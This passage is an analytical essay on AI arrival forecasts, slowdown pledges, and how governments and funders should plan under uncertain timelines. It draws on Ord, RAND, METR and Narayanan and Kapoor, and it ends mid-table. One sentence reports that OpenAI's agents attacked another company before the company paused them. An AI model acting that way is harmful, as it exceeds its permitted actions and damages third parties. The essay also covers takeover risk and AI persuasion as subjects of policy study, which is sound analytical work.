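A company that pauses until its safeguards are ready is keeping an if-then commitment. In the summer of 2026, some people in the industry also called for a broader slowdown across all development of the most advanced AI. Such a slowdown would push back the arrival date without shortening the lead time the way faster preparation does.

AI company employees called for this in a letter in July. By August, according to Axios, all the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and signed a Pacing the Frontier letter, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to, and that pacing did not mean a fixed delay. Pacing in this sense is close to the original if-then promise. In September,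 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a length for the delay, asking for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The earlier example, with a 5% yearly chance of arrival and a five-year preparation, shows roughly how much that could help. A planner who starts now has a 22.6% chance of finishing too late. If everyone's restraint delays every possible arrival date by one year, the chance falls to 18.5% (1 − 0.95^4). A two-year delay lowers it to 14.3% (1 − 0.95^3). But if the planner responds to a one-year delay by starting a year later, the chance returns to 22.6%, because none of the extra time went into preparation.

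It also has to include the companies that might otherwise reach the threshold first. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators may make a company's safety claims more believable, but the arrival date would change mainly through industry coordination and international cooperation, which no company can achieve alone.

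Competition makes those steps difficult. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that the length of any pause would depend partly on market pressure. Freedman also thought that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused, so continuing may also harm a company.

President Donald Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, so his government was unlikely to impose a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay is evidence that a company can slow down without an agreement, but it does little to change when the technology arrives if another company is ahead and keeps going.

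## How forecasters turn a wide range of dates into a plan

A delay of a year or two matters far more if advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2028 than in 2050. Forecasters disagree about which date is closer to the truth, and many are very unsure. Governments, funders and researchers still have to decide which preparations to start now.

### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI could take over AI research. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. They also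 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they do, the median forecast date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047.

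Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and for a general system that meets a more demanding standard. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the latest large survey.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central date |
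|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
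| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows come from the same survey and are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest the later date includes the time employers need to adopt the technology, but the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, so a planner should be wary of any date reported without the survey question that produced it.

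Nobody can check which forecasters are best at predicting AGI, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts did no better than anyone else. They also cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on standard tests. Only the researchers improved in the second year. That is a reason to give the superforecasters' date of 2047 somewhat less weight, though predicting test scores differs from predicting AGI.

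Forecasts also change quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at that point gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

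The last change was mainly due to a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The forecasters extrapolated from recent progress in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's estimates for a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

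### Planning with the whole range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of trying to pick the winning forecast. Well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the chance that others are right. Many of those people are also very uncertain. Kokotajlo, for example, was known for expecting AI soon, and at that time he thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work. Yet he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2050.

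Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five.

| Years from March 2026 | Chance of arrival in this period | Average yearly chance, if it has not yet arrived |
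|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 6 to 12 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 13 to 100 | 40% | 1.8% |
| later or never | 10% | – |

On Ord's forecast, a planner who starts a five-year preparation at once has a 20% chance of finishing too late, close to the 22.6% in the earlier example, where the yearly chance was always 5%. But waiting does more harm here, because the risk is highest in the years just after that planner would be ready. A one-year delay adds the chance that AI arrives in the sixth year, which is about 5.2% instead of 3.87%.

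Ord worries that ministers who hear about this uncertainty will choose the date they like best, since some expert will find it credible. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he thinks it will probably last until the change is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. The AI Futures Project's change of mind in November supports his view. Most other forecasters still disagree with the project, and even if it is right, its forecasters became confident at most about fourteen months before the date they now expect. A planner who had waited for their confidence would have too little time for most measures that need new laws, new institutions or newly trained staff.

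Ord recommends hedging against early arrival and thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of it. People who already specialise in AI risk may be doing too much, and are in danger of betting on an early date instead of only insuring against one.

If AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different, perhaps with other leading companies and much stronger public feeling about AI. Ord therefore advises planners to be less keen on measures that depend on today's companies and politicians. The arrival date can also reverse the judgement on a measure. For example, American limits on exporting advanced chips to China may slow China for a few years, but by 2035 they may have helped it by giving it a reason to build its own chip industry.

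A long project can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he used to think there was no time to write another. But with a one-in-five chance that AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives early.

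### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered the related question of when each kind of work against threats to humanity's survival would do the most good, and he identified five factors.

| Factor | How it works | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People understand distant threats poorly, so early work may address the wrong problem | Later work |
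| Course setting | Correcting a mistaken direction saves more effort the sooner it happens | Earlier work |
| Self-improvement | Training or better organisation pays off in every year that remains | Earlier work |
| Growth | Early recruitment and fundraising produce more work later | Earlier work |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that have to follow one another | Earlier work |

Nearsightedness is another name for option value. Ord thought the effects could be very large, with specific research done in 2014 perhaps having less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested it required starting only a couple of years ahead.

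He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and then turn to particular risks. That decade ended in 2024, so work on particular risks is due even on his original schedule. He had based the schedule on surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. In 2026 he argued against reducing a forecast to a single number such as a median, and his newer forecast makes early arrival likely enough that some work on particular risks could not safely have waited.

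In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for giving extra attention to scenarios in which AI arrives early. Only the people already working on the problem can help in those scenarios, whereas a later arrival would give a larger field years to prepare. Each additional piece of work usually adds less than the one before, so an hour of work now is worth more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have contributed. Cotton-Barratt thought the world might be investing too little in early scenarios, even though they were relatively unlikely.

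A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a field does one unit of work this year and grows by 20% a year. It will have done a total of 7.4 units after five years and 39.6 after twelve. If every doubling of the total is equally valuable, an extra unit is worth 5.3 times as much (39.6/7.4) when AI arrives after five years as when it arrives after twelve. This advantage applies only to work finished before AI arrives, so a project that takes six years would not benefit from it.

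### The dispute over short and long timelines

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question the common view that early scenarios deserve the most attention. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each one is and ask how much good a person's effort would do in it, which they call *leverage*.

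Their main point concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how well the future would go without one. Each of them estimated how well it would go by multiplying the chances of avoiding rule by a tiny group, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation. Taylor's figure for 2027 is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21.

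| Estimated value of a future without AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's ratings for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because Taylor gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will hold power and MacAskill gives 16%. But both rate 2035 highest, Taylor by 29% over 2027 and MacAskill by 54%. For a person trying to prevent a takeover, concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if they can reduce the risk by at least that much more in 2027 than in 2035.

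They think experienced researchers and policymakers probably can. Funders probably cannot, because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively plan for longer timelines, in which a takeover is less likely to make their efforts worthless.

The estimates are too fragile to support much of this advice. Taylor and MacAskill admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Their low figures for 2045 depend heavily on a judgement that China is more likely to lead by then and that this would make the future worse. Their method is still useful despite these doubts, because anyone who compares scenarios only by how much risk they can remove leaves out one of the two factors to be multiplied.

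Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, accepts Ord's case for broad forecasts but suggests concentrating on early scenarios, at roughly the 30th percentile. On Ord's figures that is about 2033, five years before his median. Delaney thinks early scenarios are more neglected and easier to predict. Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is also easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to change course.

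One argument Delaney collects shows how people can agree about the dates and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and will work on that scenario. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may see a real chance of avoiding it only if AI arrives late, and will work on that scenario instead.

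Some readers of Ord's essay agreed that the range was wide but still wanted most people to concentrate on early arrival. One put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. This reader argued that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, while long-term work is less useful if AI comes early. Another disputed Ord's claim that specialists were already hedging, arguing that few of them were working on ways to delay AI, even though they may not have time to solve the technical problems if it arrives soon.

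The strongest part of the case for early scenarios is the claim that short-term work transfers well, but Delaney concedes that some long-term work, such as building a community, takes many years and cannot be rushed at the end. Belgium could not train Congolese officers in five months, even once it was willing to. People who plan only for an early date may find in 2035 that they have good emergency plans but too few trained people to carry them out.

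### A slow project and a quick one

Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. A slow one, such as training researchers, produces 10 units of benefit if AI arrives after five years and none if it arrives before. A quick one produces 4 units whenever AI arrives. With a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, as in Ord's forecast, the slow project is worth 8 units on average (0.8 × 10) and the quick one 4.

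Now suppose that results count *w* times as much in the early world, for Cotton-Barratt's reason or any other. The slow project is still worth 8, because it produces nothing there. The quick one is worth

0.2 × 4*w* + 0.8 × 4 = 0.8*w* + 3.2,

which exceeds 8 only if *w* is greater than 6.

Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. In the simple model of a growing field, those rates make an extra unit of work between 3.5 and 6.6 times as valuable if AI arrives in five years as it would be if AI arrived in twelve. The break-even point of 6 is near the top of that range, so the slow project is usually better, but not by enough to make the choice clear. Including work the field has already done would favor the slow project further, because it reduces the difference between the two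 totals.

The answer depends even more on the chance of early arrival.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Slow project | Quick project, with no extra weight | The quick project wins if early results count more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 13.5 times as much |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 6 times as much |
| 35% | 6.5 | 4 | 2.8 times as much |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 1.5 times as much |
| 65% | 3.5 | 4 | 0.8 times as much |

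Lifland and colleagues give a chance of 35% to 65% for the period before 2028 alone, so their five-year figure is at least that high. At the upper end of that range, the quick project is the better choice even if early results deserve no extra weight. The argument about leverage matters most to people whose forecasts are similar to Ord's.

A funder with enough money can also support both projects. The first million spent on either usually does more than the tenth, so Ord considers the whole community's portfolio and expects individuals to specialise within it. Delaney suggests that people who already work at AI companies or hold important government posts should plan for very early dates, and school pupils for later ones, even if they all accept the same forecast.

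### RAND's advice to governments

Sarma and colleagues wrote mainly for American officials. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of their report, while the researchers directed the work, checked facts, and reviewed and revised the text.

Sarma and colleagues begin with a common argument for assuming that AGI will come soon. Governments that prepare for the early 2030s will merely have built expertise and testing capacity too early if AGI arrives in 2050, but the harm could be severe if they prepare for 2050 and it arrives in the early 2030s. The researchers accept much of this argument but point out that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed early rules also do harm that is hard to see, since nobody can count the research they discouraged.

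They therefore start with robust measures, such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking what these systems can do and setting up forums for international cooperation. For other policies, they recommend a different signal in each area.

Security policy should be based on what models have been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. AI companies' capability thresholds rest on the same reasoning. Officials need access to models before release and staff who can evaluate them. Sarma and colleagues would plan for the earlier plausible dates here, because having unneeded testing capacity is much less harmful than being caught unprepared.

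Sarma and colleagues advise governments to keep supporting research, training and computing infrastructure whatever the forecasts, because these investments take years to mature and stopping and restarting them wastes money. This is the least convincing part of their advice, because government support for AI research may itself bring the arrival date forward, leaving less time for other preparations. They recognise elsewhere that forecasts can also bring the date forward by attracting money and talent, citing Moore's law, which chipmakers turned from an observation into a target.

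Economic policy can respond to effects that officials observe, such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity. But the government has to prepare the programs first, and better unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and benefits that workers can take from job to job take years to legislate and set up. If officials start writing the laws when people lose their jobs, the help will arrive after the worst of the disruption. Even schemes already in place might fail if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, because workers would have few new jobs to retrain for.

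Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some company leaders expect AGI within one to four years, which would be too soon to complete many of these preparations. They recommend starting immediately with the ones that can be finished fastest.

### Triggers for a review

Sarma and colleagues want governments to keep policies up to date by naming observable events that would make them reconsider their assumptions. In their two examples, planners should revise any plan that relies on a late date if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

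Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI milestones should trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, people argue about what it means once AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues see these indicators as a way to organise regular reviews.

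If a trigger only requires a review, a badly chosen one leads to no more than an unnecessary meeting, but a good one is also easier to ignore. Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence reviewed the Ten Year Rule every year after 1928 and kept renewing it. A government can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand who must hold the review, how soon, and which plans they have to defend or change.

By late 2026, neither of RAND's examples had a clear answer. METR measures a model's software ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two working days,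 a fifth of the 80 hours in two working weeks.

Getting from 16 hours to 80 takes a little over two doublings. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a model would reach 80 hours about nine months after METR's test in March, around the end of the year. This is only an extrapolation, and a company could not leave a model unsupervised on an important project if it fails half the time. The more immediate problem is that METR's tests could no longer measure what the trigger depends on. Sarma and colleagues had warned that leading tests often become too easy within two years.

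The share of AI research that AI has automated is harder to define. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. On this measure, AI had not passed RAND's halfway mark.

METR then published the report that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure for well-defined tasks could be between 1.3 and 3. Infobae's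 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number.

At Anthropic, progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed before AI had automated half the research. Staff had achieved this mostly by using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Sarma and colleagues chose automation as an indicator because it could speed up AI progress. A planner who watched only the share of automated work would have missed the speedup at Anthropic, so governments should also track the pace of progress.

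*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. Anthropic had promised its own analysis but had not yet given its answer when METR reported.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. It covers only one company, and METR's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration,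 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and McCandlish said that publishing it might show rivals how to go faster. Sarma and colleagues had expected companies to be reluctant to share such figures, and suggested that governments could arrange for them to be shared. Officials could review the evidence properly in confidence, without giving it to competitors, but they would need enough technical staff to understand it, and hiring them takes time.

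## Whether gradual progress justifies waiting

Some people expect AI to change the world over decades and conclude that governments can wait to regulate it. Officials would see problems develop over years and could then write rules based on evidence instead of guesses.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

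Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma are true, so a government cannot use it to decide when to act. People who favour waiting stress how little is known early on. If Parliament had built the permanent law of motoring around dust, it would have had to start again once crashes and exhaust fumes turned out to matter more. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had a similar gap, with no specific rules for general-purpose models.

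In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe other drawbacks of early rules. A law may label all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", although they range from making decisions about customers to reading scanned forms. Requiring a licence to build powerful models would leave fewer companies making them, and a flaw in one popular model could then affect every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

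Restrictions can also block useful work. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption in a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The US government once limited exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read any private message, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

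The best argument for waiting is that it keeps options open. A law is hard to reverse once companies and regulators have organised themselves around it, and planners learn more each year about which dangers are real.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor want now

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" technology to mean something like electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise their workforces.

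They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that governments should wait. The table sorts their main recommendations by how firmly they make them.

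| Their advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Do now, whatever happens to AI | Fund research on risks, hire technical experts, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, build early-warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers |
| Do now, but be ready to change course | Encourage competition and openly available models, divide oversight among several regulators |
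| Avoid | Licences to build or distribute powerful models, bans on *open-weight* models (those anyone can download and run) |

The first row contains robust measures, most of which Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies. They also say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as these appear. They disagree with people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence mainly about which measures to take. By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed a little, since Kapoor and Narayanan called American export controls on chips a modest intervention and thought that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time.

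A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Anyone who argues for delaying governance because change is gradual must assume that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps, that adoption will be slow, that harm comes from adoption and not from capability alone, and that institutions respond faster than harm builds up. Narayanan and Kapoor do not need the first assumption, because they think the economic effects would be slow however fast AI methods improved. They reject the last, and consider slow regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

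### Smooth growth can still be fast

Overall, AI capabilities have grown steadily. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, an increase close to that rate.

Particular abilities have changed much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The best verified AI score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July and 63% in September. An official who needed to prepare for this ability would have had about six months, but would have seen an ordinary year if they watched only Epoch's average.

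Neither measure is fully reliable. Astra scored 99.9% on the same puzzles on the same day when it ran with different supporting software, so the score depends partly on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the tasks easiest to test are the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which is weak evidence that it can practise law.

Even gradual progress may leave little time to prepare. If the length of the software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic estimated, it will grow 512-fold in three years, which is less time than the EU took to pass the AI Act. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows why evidence that progress is gradual is not enough to show that it will be slow. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually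 at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The assumption of slow adoption has better support. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

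That is faster than "decades", but the survey counts a firm that uses AI for an occasional email the same as one that has reorganised around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey of firms can also understate adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarises recent research showing that use varies greatly with firm size. If large firms use AI more, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it.

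Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with little measurable benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In September, MIT Sloan reported a similar finding in software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently not the only limit on output.

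Employment data also suggest slow change overall. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an August update of their "Canaries" study, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap may have other causes, such as earlier over-hiring in technology companies. If AI is responsible, one group has undergone a sharp change that national averages do not show.

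The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that adoption has been fastest at AI companies. Few other firms could adopt AI as quickly, because an AI developer does not have to buy the product or wait for a supplier to adapt it. But AI research is also the use of AI most likely to speed up the technology's progress, and it would barely show up in national surveys.

### Harm without adoption

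A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff before the system can harm patients, but a criminal who wants to attack the hospital's network needs only access to a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this difference. They use slow adoption to argue that jobs will change gradually, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

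Kapoor and Narayanan have some evidence that defenders can gain more than attackers. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years been better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders used the tools to repair their own systems, which they know better than outsiders do. The earlier arrival of internet worms went less smoothly, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time too.

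Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so keeping a dangerous model private delays public access to similar capabilities by only that long. Suppose the gap is six months and a hospital needs three years to replace its vulnerable equipment. To finish before similar models are freely available, the hospital has to start two and a half years before the dangerous model exists. Kapoor and Narayanan use the short gap to argue against relying on restrictions, but it is just as strong an argument against waiting to strengthen defences.

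AI can also do harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks came mainly from deploying AI and that organisations would shut down and redesign a system that misbehaved in less important settings. OpenAI did pause and change its systems, but only after its agents attacked another company.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and others (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. It does not settle whether their prediction is right,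 because people often give to charity willingly, as they had pointed out about an earlier test.

The third assumption therefore holds for some harms but not others. Job losses, unfair decisions by public agencies and dependence on a few suppliers can grow only as organisations adopt AI, but cyberattacks, fraud and accidents inside AI companies can grow without that adoption.

### How quickly governments respond

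Governments sometimes regulate successfully after the event. After American share prices briefly collapsed in the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new limits, including automatic halts in trading. Acting afterwards was acceptable because the collapse was visible at once and did little lasting damage.

Britain took a wait-and-see approach to regulating AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this policy back to October 2016, when a parliamentary committee wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found existing rules sufficient and thought many hopes and fears about AI were exaggerated. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, the government asked regulators to focus on serious dangers rather than "hypothetical or low risks".

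In 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The Lords committee had proposed a global summit by the end of 2019. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but its official update on AI in September 2026 still listed no bill to do so.

By waiting, Britain avoided writing a law before officials understood general-purpose models. But by 2022 the government had learned nothing about testing such models from the wait, because it had not yet built an organisation to test them. It could have founded the institute years earlier without choosing any particular law. ChatGPT then removed much of the original reason for waiting, but four years later Britain had still not passed the law.

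Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulating procedures and vetoes for slowing ordinary policymaking in the United States. They suspect this slowness is one reason emergency powers look attractive, since the president can use them alone. A government that puts off ordinary policy work may therefore end up with the drastic restrictions that supporters of waiting most want to avoid.

### Slow adoption as a policy

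In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how fast a society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be disastrous. They found that the society should adopt it gradually, because it can learn about the danger along the way.

In their model, every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it cannot switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's power. An industry should switch when

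extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lasting loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The lasting loss is the value of the damage and of the old technology's output.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the probability starts at *μ*₀, then after *t* quiet years it is

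*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀e^(−*λt*)).

A quiet year is informative here because the planner does not know whether there is any risk. In the earlier worked example, the planner knew the yearly risk was 5% and so learned nothing from a quiet year.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. The probability of a disaster starts at 20%, with an average wait of ten years if one is coming. Half the industries that adopt cannot switch back, and their yearly damage ranges evenly from one to five times what they produce. The new technology starts 10% more productive than the old one, which improves by 1% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 5%.

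| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Industries that should have switched, if the new technology improves 3% a year | The same, if it improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 5 | 13% | 3% | 3% |
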